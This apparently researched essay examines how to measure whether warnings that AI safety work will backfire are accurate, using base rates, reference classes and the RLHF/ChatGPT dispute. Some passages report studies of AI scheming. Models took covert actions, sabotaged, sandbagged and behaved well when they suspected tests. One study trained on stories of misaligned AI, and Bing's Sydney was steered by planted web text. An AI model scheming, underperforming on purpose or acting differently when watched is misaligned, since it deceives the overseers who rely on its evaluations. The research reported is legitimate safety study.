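# Estimating how often backfire warnings are right from a few AI safety cases

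## What a backfire warning is and how its accuracy is measured

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people who do this work worry that parts of it have the opposite effect. One long-standing worry is that alignment research, which makes an AI system follow its developer's intentions more reliably, also tends to make the system a better product. The developer can then spend the extra revenue on training a more powerful and possibly more dangerous successor. This worry leads to a rule of thumb that people should be wary of safety work that also makes AI more useful. The rule is an example of a backfire warning, which is a rule that marks some proposed actions as likely to make things worse and leaves others unmarked.

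In an early statement of the idea, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) called the unwanted gains "capabilities externalities" and asked safety researchers to report them alongside their safety results. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) described how the damage might come about, including through profits and through useful systems that help engineers build the next generation. Applicants for safety funding can also present ordinary AI development as risk reduction. Even talk about danger can draw attention to how powerful the technology might become, and concern about AI risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Guest et al. doubt parts of this account, because so many people already try to make AI more capable that accidental contributions from safety research may add little.

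A backfire warning about a single project is right if the project left the risk higher than it would otherwise have been. A real side effect alone does not make the warning right. Guest and colleagues count alignment work as counterproductive only where it does more to speed up dangerous capabilities than to strengthen the safeguards against them. A warning used as a general rule is informative if the projects it marks backfire more often than those it does not mark, even if most of the marked projects do not backfire.

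An action backfires when people take it to reduce a risk and it leaves that risk higher than it would have been had nobody acted. This is also called sign reversal. Because the comparison is with this counterfactual, several things that look like backfiring don't count. If a foundation pays for alignment research that a company would have paid for anyway, a possibility that Guest and colleagues raise, the grant has failed to help but has not raised the risk. A project that gives developers a useful trick has a drawback, but it has not backfired if it still lowers the risk on balance. A rise in risk after an action also doesn't show that the action backfired, since the risk may have been rising already.

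### The warnings in circulation

The usefulness warning is one of many. In June 2026 Elias Schmied, who knew of no good general list of downside risks, published *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. The list includes capability spillover, which can come from technical results or from the talent, funding and attention that safety work attracts. It also includes polarisation, since activists can turn people against their own cause, and weak or misleading research, which can create a false sense of security. Policy can also do harm, because concentrating control over AI raises the risk of authoritarian rule, while spreading it out raises the risk of misuse. "Net negative" is a broader idea than backfire as defined above, and some of Schmied's other entries are not backfires. For instance, if future AI systems have moral standing, controlling them could be a serious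 wrong even if it lowers the risk of an AI takeover.

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, warns that solving some safety problems can backfire by bringing deployment forward. Some problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until they are solved. Others are obscure enough that leaders may deploy a system without noticing them. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and researchers have less time for the obscure problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that effort is better spent making obscure problems legible.

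Readers of the post disputed the premise that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead whether or not legible problems are solved, solving one doesn't make them move sooner, and the warning is applied to work that does no harm in this way. Dai notes a different objection, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some obscure problems become tractable only after people have learned from the legible ones. Christiano's example was RLHF, a method of training models on human ratings. The net effect of RLHF on risk is still disputed.

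All of these are mechanisms that could cause harm, and none has a measured error rate. The writers' own estimates are loose. Guest and colleagues order their problems by how much harm they expect from each, but say they made no rigorous attempt at a ranking. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at perhaps 60% and says this estimate would easily change. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected similar mechanisms in *Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, doubts that anyone can weigh them against the benefits precisely enough to avoid an arbitrary judgment.

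The authors also disagree about which mechanisms deserve attention. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* rests its whole case on the claim that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, so reckless ones pull ahead. Schmied considered a closely related argument, that safety-minded developers slow down relative to their rivals, but left it off the main list as somewhat falsified by Anthropic's rise to the front. A record of past cases might help decide between these views, but neither author has one.

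The closest thing to a measurement is evidence about a mechanism. *Safetywashing* (2024) deals with safety benchmarks on which scores rise with general capability. Such a correlation can help show that a line of work is entangled with usefulness, and so that the warning applies to it, but it doesn't show whether the work then raised the risk.

False warnings can also do harm. One commenter on Dai's post argued that fear of advancing capabilities has driven people away from promising alignment ideas, and that this loss almost certainly outweighs any slowing of AI progress. This is also an opinion, with no count to support it. Still, it shows why a score for a backfire warning has to include the harmless projects it flags as well as the harmful ones.

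### The two-by-two table

Medicine and weather forecasting both use a four-cell table to count the two kinds of error. Each past action goes into one cell, according to whether the warning marked it and whether it backfired. The table below uses invented numbers for 20 past actions, 4 of which backfired.

| Invented example | Backfired | Did not backfire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the warning | 3 (hits) | 8 (false alarms) | 11 |
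| Unmarked | 1 (miss) | 8 (correct passes) | 9 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Five measures come out of it.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that backfired | 4/20 = 20% |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | Share of backfired cases that the warning marked | 3/4 = 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of cases that did not backfire but that the warning marked | 8/16 = 50% |
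| Predictive value | Share of marked cases that backfired | 3/11 = 27% |
| Likelihood ratio | Hit rate divided by false alarm rate | 75/50 = 1.5 |

The table shows that this warning caught three of the four backfires but was wrong about eight of the eleven projects it marked, so a supporter and a critic can both cite it accurately. The likelihood ratio uses both columns of the table to compare how often the warning marks projects that backfire with how often it marks the others. Here the ratio is 1.5, which means the warning marks backfiring projects 1.5 times as often. At a ratio of 1, it would mark both groups equally often, and a mark would carry no information. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives a rough scale for medical tests, on which a ratio between 1 and 2 is a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of disease and a ratio must exceed 10 to count as large.

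"Hit rate" means different things in different fields. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* uses it as the table above does, for the share of events that forecasters predicted. In research on policing, such as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017), it means the share of searches that turn up contraband, which is a predictive value. The invented warning therefore has a hit rate of 75% in the forecasting sense and 27% in the policing sense. The National Weather Service also distinguishes the false alarm rate, which is 50% here, from the false alarm *ratio*, the share of marked cases that turned out harmless, which is 73% here.

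A warning's measured accuracy depends on how broadly people read it. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 2,162 men who had a blood test for prostate cancer followed by a biopsy. At a low cutoff, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a hit rate of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, a false alarm rate of 84%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.16, and 26% of the flagged men had significant cancer, compared with 23% of the whole group. Nearly doubling the cutoff cut the hit rate to 72% and the false alarm rate to 43%, which raised the likelihood ratio to about 1.7.

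The warning "makes AI more useful" also has a cutoff, though nobody has written it down. Read loosely, it covers most alignment research, because the same techniques often reduce risk and increase usefulness. A warning that broad would mark nearly every project that backfires this way, but a mark would be weak evidence that any particular project will backfire. If the warning had any value, it would be as evidence that the few unmarked projects are unlikely to backfire this way. In the prostate data, only 10 of the 273 unmarked men, under 4%, had significant cancer.

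### What the base rate does to a warning

Someone deciding whether to go ahead with a marked project wants the predictive value, the chance that this project will backfire. That number depends on the base rate as well as on the warning. Bayes' rule gives the connection. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *B* for the base rate:

predictive value = (*H* × *B*) / (*H* × *B* + *F* × (1 − *B*))

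The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of backfire for a marked project are the odds before the warning multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the invented example, the starting odds are 4 to 16, or 0.25, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375. Dividing 0.375 by 1.375 converts these odds back to a probability of 27%, the same answer as counting 3 out of 11.

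In the next table, the invented warning has the same hit rate of 75% and false alarm rate of 50%, and only the frequency of backfiring changes.

| Base rate (invented) | Chance of backfire if marked | Chance of backfire if unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 20% | 27% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 7% | 3% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

At a base rate of 50%, a marked project will more likely than not do harm. At 5%, about thirteen of every fourteen marked projects are harmless. Two people who agree on how good the warning is can therefore still disagree about whether to heed it, if they disagree about how often safety work backfires.

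The same thing happens with real tests. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) describes a liver scan whose abnormal results were correct 88% of the time in a group of patients three-quarters of whom had liver abnormalities. In a group where only a quarter had them, abnormal results would be correct 45% of the time. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, even an eye scan with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to only a little over a third. Nothing in the literature on backfire gives reason to think any warning has a ratio near 20.

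These calculations assume that the hit rate and the false alarm rate stay constant when the base rate changes. Parikh and colleagues caution that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, since early disease is harder to tell from health. Similarly, a backfire warning might catch flagrant backfires and miss slight ones, in which case a hit rate calculated from famous disasters would overstate the share of all backfires it catches.

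People with a long list of mechanisms may also want to combine several warnings about one project. Bayes' rule lets them multiply the warnings' ratios only if, among projects that backfire and also among those that do not, a mark from one warning does not make a mark from another more likely. Two warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each would then raise the invented 20% to 36%. But the usefulness warning and Dai's legibility warning would both tend to mark work that makes a product ready for release, so two marks on such a project may amount to little more than one.

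### What each cell requires someone to know

To count a case as a hit, we have to know that the warning covered the action before the outcome was clear, and that the risk ended up higher than it would have been without the action. The prostate study used a biopsy to settle the second point, and Monaghan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the biopsy was always right. There is no equivalent test for a research grant or a law, so we have to rely on a verdict, which is a judgement on whether the case backfired. Informed people may reach different verdicts.

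A warning is a false alarm if the action it marked left the risk no higher than it would otherwise have been. The lack of a visible disaster does not show this, because the action may have raised the risk slightly or may still raise it. A miss is a backfire from an action the warning did not mark, so it can be counted only if someone notices it without the warning giving them a reason to look.

Correct passes are actions that the warning left unmarked and that did no harm. They are probably the hardest cell to fill, because people have little reason to write about them. Calculating the false alarm rate requires a count of them, and the likelihood ratio depends on that rate. A collection of notorious backfires is enough to calculate only the hit rate. The predictive value requires a complete list of marked projects with their verdicts, but such a list does not show whether the unmarked projects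 did any better.

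## Choosing which actions to count

Anyone filling in a two-by-two table must first choose which past actions to count. That choice can change the base rate more than tenfold, even among people who agree about everything that happened.

### One action, several rates

A reference class is the group used to calculate a rate. An action belongs to many reference classes, and the rate may differ between them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. The share was only 10% among the former Boy Scouts in the crowd and 33% among the Canadians. Alfred, who was in the crowd, is a Canadian former Boy Scout, so the chance that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. An old rule is to use the narrowest class with enough data. This excludes the 99% figure, because the scouts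 and the Canadians are both parts of the crowd, but it doesn't settle which of the other two figures to use, since neither group contains the other. Canadian former Boy Scouts are a narrower class, but Alfred is its only member, so it has too little data.

Philosophers had long treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival views face it as well. Someone who thinks a probability is only a degree of belief might be 30% confident that a project will backfire. If past frequencies make 30% reasonable, she has to say which frequencies, so she faces the same problem. If nothing makes it reasonable, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it.

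As a partial remedy, Hájek proposed that every probability is really conditional, so "the chance of backfire" is incomplete until someone adds "given that this is an AI safety project" or "given that this is a company". Alfred's three figures then no longer contradict each other, because each has a different condition. But a ticket inspector deciding whether to stop Alfred still needs one number, and Hájek conceded that this practical problem remains.

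The founding of OpenAI raises the same difficulty. It was partly motivated by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so OpenAI could go on a list of AI safety projects alongside research grants and training courses. It could also go on a list of technology companies or of movements trying to shape a new technology. There is no reason to expect the three lists to give the same rate, and there is no general rule for choosing among them.

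The definition of backfire leaves out nearly all technology companies because their founders were not trying to reduce a risk, so only a short list of companies whose founders meant to make a technology safer remains. AI safety projects and movements are also poor comparisons for OpenAI. Most AI safety projects are far smaller than OpenAI and could hardly change the overall risk in either direction. A movement is larger than OpenAI and contains many organisations, so adding OpenAI to a list of movements would mix a single organisation with whole movements.

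Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two forecasters use different classes, so one gives each of 50 projects a 40% chance of backfiring and the other gives each a 10% chance (all numbers here are invented). Those 50 projects are themselves a class. If 6 of them (12%) backfire, the first forecaster's 40% was clearly too high and can be corrected. If the forecasters repeat this wherever they disagree, they end up with similar numbers for most cases, though the number for any single case may still be arbitrary.

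The method needs many cases whose outcomes people agree on. If the two forecasters had disagreed about only two unrelated projects and neither had backfired, that result would be weak evidence about which forecaster was right, because it would have a 36% chance under the first forecast and an 81% chance under the second. A collection of research grants might include enough cases, but too few major AI laboratories have been founded to use the method on them.

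### What counts as one case

A hypothetical history contains three movements, with 12 organisations and 200 projects between them. In one movement, three organisations backfired, and the harm outweighed everything else the movement achieved. Six projects backfired, four inside those three organisations and two in organisations that did good overall. The last column of the table applies the earlier example's invented warning, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

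| Unit (all numbers invented) | Backfired | Base rate | Chance of backfire if marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements | 1 of 3 | 33% | 43% |
| Organisations | 3 of 12 | 25% | 33% |
| Projects | 6 of 200 | 3% | 4% |

All three base rates are correct. A critic of AI safety can report that one movement in three made things worse, and a defender can report that 97% of projects did not, without the two disagreeing about any fact.

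The best unit to count is the one that matches the decision someone has to make. A funder considering a single grant needs the rate for projects of about that size, and someone thinking of starting a laboratory needs the rate for organisations. Unfortunately, the decisions with the largest stakes tend to have the fewest precedents. Although the project rate comes from 200 cases, a low rate among small projects is weak evidence about whether a large organisation will backfire.

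The last column of the table also assumes that the warning works equally well at every level, which is probably false. "This work also makes AI more useful" describes a project. An organisation runs many projects, so someone has to decide how many must be marked for the organisation to count as marked. Suppose the warning marks 30% of projects at random and one marked project is enough. An organisation with 16 projects would then have a chance above 99% of being marked, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. If most of an organisation's projects had to be marked, the warning might still distinguish between organisations, but it would be a different warning with its own hit rate and false alarm rate.

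Counting also gives every case the same weight. If one of the six harmful projects did more damage than the other 194 did good, the 3% base rate would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to whether the work as a whole was worth doing.

### Cases that depend on each other

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are too closely connected to be three separate tests of whether founding a laboratory out of concern about AI risk backfires. Worry about Google's control of DeepMind helped to motivate OpenAI's founders, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. Whether each founding backfired also depends heavily on whether competition between laboratories has brought dangerous systems closer, so someone who changes their mind about that will probably change all three verdicts at once.

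Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for unrelated cases and 1 for cases that always turn out alike. If *n* cases each have variance *v* and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For unrelated cases it would be *v*/*n*. The effective number is the number of unrelated cases that would give an average with the same variance:

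effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six cases with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent cases. The next table gives the effective number for several invented correlations.

| Cases counted | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

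The effective number of cases never exceeds 1/*r*, however many are added. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is 2, so a longer list of similar foundings would add almost no information.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI laboratories, but people can work out the value their own opinions imply. If the base rate is *B*, learning that one case backfired raises the probability that another did to *B* + *r*(1 − *B*). With an invented base rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the probability rises to 60%. People can estimate how likely it is that founding Anthropic backfired, then estimate it again as if they were certain that founding OpenAI had. If their estimate rises from 20% to 84%, their correlation is 0.8 and the three foundings count as about 1.2 cases.

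The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair, which is rarely true of projects. In the invented history, projects may be correlated with others in the same organisation but barely with the rest, so the formula applies to each organisation separately. If the 200 projects are spread evenly across the 12 organisations, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each, they are equivalent to about 78 independent cases. The correlation can also be negative. If the founders of one laboratory learn from a backfire at another, their own laboratory is less likely to have one, and the pair carries more information than two unrelated cases.

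When one action influences another, scoring them separately can also count the same harm twice, and the formula does not correct for this. For example, if OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, any harm OpenAI did is a consequence of both foundings.

### Techniques, where the alternative can be run

Researchers can train one model with a technique and another without it, then compare the two, but they can't observe how AI would have developed if OpenAI hadn't been founded in 2015. Training techniques are therefore an attractive place to look for rates of backfire, and two recent studies illustrate this kind of evidence.

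The first concerns a warning about safety writing itself. Language models learn from internet text, including a lot of writing about how AI systems might deceive people or seize power, and some people worry that this writing teaches models to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

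The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

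| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misbehaving AI raised the share of misaligned choices by six points on questions that matched the stories and left it unchanged on the others. After post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model trained on the added stories chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the stories only near the end of initial training, some of the increase remained after post-training.

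So even here, the verdict depends on what someone counts. The same documents did harm on one set of questions before post-training, made no difference on another, and appeared to help after post-training. The six-point rise is also less secure than the number of questions suggests. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers could not repeat the runs with different random starting points. Their error bars come from rewording the questions, so they don't measure how much two otherwise identical training runs would differ, though the researchers cite other work that found training fairly stable across such repeats. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is larger, but the filter removed science fiction and general talk about AI as well as safety research, so we can't tell how much of the effect safety researchers caused.

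The second study tested training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Such training could teach a model to hide its scheming better. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) summarises this joint study with OpenAI, in which researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from written rules against deception. They trained the models on a narrow set of situations and tested them on 26 evaluations covering a wider range of misbehaviour, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

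The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. In further experiments on o3, the researchers found that such reasoning caused the model to take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test, and it might disappear in ordinary use.

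A separate comparison helps show whether anti-scheming training is to blame for models' greater awareness of tests. In an OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities, with no anti-scheming training, the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This awareness can evidently grow without any safety work. Apollo Research does not conclude that the technique backfired, and the measured behaviour improved a great deal. But a model would score well on these tests whether it had stopped scheming or learned to conceal it. Training a model without the technique provides the missing comparison, but the tests may still measure the wrong thing.

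### Why a rate from techniques may not carry over

Suppose someone collected 100 experiments of this kind and found that 5 techniques had backfired (the numbers are invented). It would be a mistake to use 5% as the base rate for founding a laboratory or passing a law. Developers can drop a technique that fails in testing, and many of the 5 would therefore never have affected the world. An organisation is much harder to undo once it has hired hundreds of people and attracted competitors.

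Strategic actions also do much of their good or harm through other people's reactions. A new laboratory may prompt rivals to hurry, or persuade a government to pay attention. An experiment that compares two models doesn't measure these reactions, yet several warnings are mainly about them, including Dai's argument that solving visible safety problems brings deployment forward. Such an experiment could still support one step in an argument about strategy. If it showed that anti-scheming training makes models look safer than they are, that would support the worry about a false sense of security, but it wouldn't show how developers would respond.

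DiGiovanni (2026) raises a more general doubt in *Cluelessness*. He argues that we can trust intuitive comparisons of strategies only when we understand in some depth how the strategies work and have seen consistent success in similar settings. He thinks we have neither when we try to improve the whole long-term future, where methods that worked on familiar problems could actively mislead us. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people also have crude models and overlook things in ordinary decisions, where presumably they are not helpless. DiGiovanni replies that we become helpless only past a threshold, which we reach when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in what we don't know.

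Ngo's objection gives some reason to reject a blanket refusal to generalise. A funder may reasonably learn about one research grant from 50 earlier grants without fully understanding any of them. But the objection gives much less support for generalising from training techniques to the founding of laboratories, because both the mechanism and the scale are different.

### Would a theory of the right class help?

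In July 2026 DiGiovanni answered questions about this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can. The thread, Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), includes a direct test of how much a better reference class could help. Ngo had earlier asked whether a theory of society and politics as good as twentieth-century economics would tell people how to found AI safety movements effectively. DiGiovanni had said no, because founding a movement that improves the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover. Ben West, a long-time participant in effective altruism, then asked him to suppose there were an equally good theory of the right class, "movements trying to shape transformative technologies".

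West asked which obstacle mattered most. People might not have developed the theory yet. It might be impossible to check, because nobody observes the far future. Or it might work but be useless, because considerations that no theory can reach decide the outcome. DiGiovanni said it was mostly the first, though he was open to the others. He thought people wouldn't strictly need to observe the far future to have a useful theory. But successful forecasts of the next few years wouldn't show that the theory was precise enough about the distant future, and a theory developed without such checks would have to capture an enormous web of causes. He suspected that we would still have no idea which actions were best, but admitted that he couldn't picture what a "comparably good" theory would look like.

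The two also disagreed about which past events count as evidence. DiGiovanni thinks effective altruists have many times discovered that an apparently good action was bad, and that we should expect more such discoveries. His clearest example is the campaign to eat less beef, which looks much worse if people switch to chicken, because many more animals then suffer. West replied that people had discussed that problem since at least 2007. He also recalled someone telling him in 2015 that MIRI, an early AI safety organisation, did more harm than good by drawing attention to powerful AI. He thought people had known about these risks but misjudged their size. DiGiovanni answered that they had known about them only roughly, without seeing the specific ways the harm would happen, and that such cases still count.

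Another participant thought the movement was too young to provide useful evidence and proposed looking back a thousand years, to inventions like gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while seeking eternal life. West doubted this reference class too, because researchers who study the lasting effects of historical events tend to find them weaker than people imagine.

DiGiovanni asks whether an action improves everything that will ever happen, which is harder to judge than whether a backfire warning is right about a single risk. A theory of technology movements could be useless for his purpose and still give a rough idea of how often such movements increase the danger they oppose. West's class is the more promising of the two for scoring warnings, but choosing it doesn't settle what counts as a case. Counting the nuclear disarmament movement as one case will give a different rate from counting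 each national campaign separately, even under the same theory.

### Fixing the class in advance

No rule determines the correct class, so the main protection against picking one for the answer it gives is to choose before looking at the outcomes. The problems above suggest some rules for making that choice.

1. Start with the decision. If a funder wants to know whether to make research grants, the unit is a grant, and the rate for movements belongs elsewhere.
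2. Write an entry test that does not mention results and that a stranger could apply. "Organisations started between 2010 and 2022 whose founding documents give reducing AI risk as a purpose" would do. "Influential safety organisations" would not, because people learn who was influential only afterwards.
3. Decide how to treat renewals, mergers and spin-offs. A grant that a funder renewed three times could be one case or four.
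4. Name the risk, the way of measuring it and the date of measurement. Tice and colleagues' results before and after post-training show how much can depend on this.
5. List the cases that probably influenced each other, choose a range for their correlation, and report the effective number beside the raw count.
6. Choose one or two rival classes at the same time and publish the rates for all of them. If the warning looks useful in one class and useless in another, readers should know.

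These rules work poorly for famous cases, because anyone who writes an entry test today already has an opinion about how OpenAI turned out and can tell whether the test would include it. Reporting several classes reduces this bias. For grants and organisations that are just starting, a funder can write the list and the rules before anyone knows the results.

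## Judging whether an action backfired when the alternative was never seen

Every case on the list needs a verdict, and the verdict rests on a subtraction:

effect of an action = risk with the action − risk without it

An action backfires when it raises the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12% after some founders started a laboratory, and would have been 10% if they hadn't (both numbers are invented). Founding the laboratory then backfired, because it raised the risk by two percentage points.

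Nobody can observe the second term, because the founders either start the laboratory or don't, and only one of those outcomes happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers get around it by giving a drug to a random half of a large group of patients, so that the other half shows roughly what would have happened without the drug. OpenAI has no such comparison group, because we can observe only the world in which it was founded.

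The first term is also hard to know, because no instrument measures the current probability of a catastrophe. People can observe investment, release dates and what models do in tests, and they have to infer both terms from those facts.

### Contribution, replacement and harm

People who disagree about whether an action backfired are often answering different questions. Three people can all be right when one says the action contributed to what followed, another says someone else would have done the same thing a few months later, and a third says the result was good anyway.

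Suppose a safety researcher devises a training trick, and a company uses it in a product that attracts $10 billion of investment. If a rival's engineers were six months from finding the same trick, she contributed to the investment mostly by bringing it forward six months. Her effect on the risk is whatever those six months change, plus anything that differs because her version came first. The earlier product might deprive safety researchers of time they needed, but it might also alarm governments into acting sooner, which could reduce the risk.

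### Two standards for one history

Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more powerful over the past decade. Their stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but he thinks they mostly did the reverse.

He doesn't claim to know that this harmed the world, because he says he can't reliably reason about large-scale consequences. But he is confident that people produced the opposite of their stated goal, which he calls pessimization, and that nobody should trust such people with great power.

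An action backfires under a harm standard if it raises the risk, and under a goal standard if it brings about the opposite of what people intended. Researchers who speed up AI by a year and safety research by a month have failed by the goal standard, but they may still have lowered the risk if the earlier start gave governments time to prepare.

The goal standard is easier to apply because it doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but it still requires a counterfactual. One reader pointed out that the charge holds for the safety community as a whole only if alignment would be further along, at today's level of capability, had the community never existed. This reader thought the community had helped. Another reader, more sympathetic to Ngo, agreed that the charge was implausible in that form.

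Only the harm standard matches the definition of backfire. A reader who accepts everything Ngo is confident about still wouldn't know which column of the two-by-two table the case belongs in.

### What RLHF added to ChatGPT

People argue most about the case of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains models on human ratings. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible and the launch raised the risk, RLHF is a strong example of safety work that backfired because it was useful.

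Paul Christiano, who led some of that early work at OpenAI, defended it in 2023. He thought RLHF mattered little to what AI companies were then earning, because supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good example answers, works nearly as well. He argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues instead. In his view, it drew so much attention because the public had badly underestimated language models, and people would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued, much as Guest and colleagues did, that safety research does little to advance AI unintentionally.

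Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 to far less excitement. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal between the two releases. He had seen direct comparisons of a supervised version and an RLHF version of that model, and the differences were real but modest.

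Ngo offers newer evidence, some of it from his time at OpenAI. In 2021, John Schulman's team was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and OpenAI dropped the unreliable browsing. Another former colleague, who was on the reinforcement learning team but didn't work on WebGPT, recalls telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously weak.

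This is good evidence that people who wanted to make AI safe helped build ChatGPT's direct predecessor. It doesn't show how much RLHF contributed compared with the format, the better underlying model or the decision to release ChatGPT to the public for free.

Ngo cites InstructGPT for that, a model OpenAI trained in the same period to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo adds in square brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. If so, the comparison would directly test RLHF against the substitute Christiano proposed, and RLHF would have made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

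OpenAI's sentence doesn't include the words in brackets, and the abstract of the InstructGPT paper also makes the hundredfold comparison with GPT-3 itself. In the figure Ngo cites, the other models are scored against the supervised 175-billion-parameter model. The distinction matters because InstructGPT's training included a supervised stage before RLHF, so a comparison with plain GPT-3 attributes the gains from both stages to RLHF.

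The hundredfold figure may also be too high. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, told Ngo that InstructGPT had probably overfitted, meaning that it had learned the tastes of the raters who were judging it. Ngo at first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but when a reader pressed him, he conceded that overfitting could plausibly make the figure much smaller. He then made a narrower complaint, that Christiano had published a striking result about RLHF and left it out when assessing RLHF's effects.

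Ngo's other comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which gave some unhinged replies. He says Microsoft hadn't trained it with RLHF. When Habryka made the same argument in 2023, he said he was relying on an outside observer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney also read web pages while answering, and users planted text online to steer it, so its worse behaviour had more than one possible cause. Even so, the episode is a problem for Christiano's argument, because it suggests that products that differ modestly on ordinary tasks can behave very differently once the public starts provoking them.

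Overall, the evidence makes it likely that RLHF helped ChatGPT succeed, but how much is still unclear. The most striking number in the dispute doesn't isolate RLHF's contribution.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano found it hard to believe that nobody else would have applied RLHF to language models. He thought Schulman's team, which was already focused on reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good.

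Habryka didn't accept Schulman as a replacement, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He looked for a team that had developed RLHF independently of the alignment researchers and couldn't find one. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came out, and he excluded it because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.

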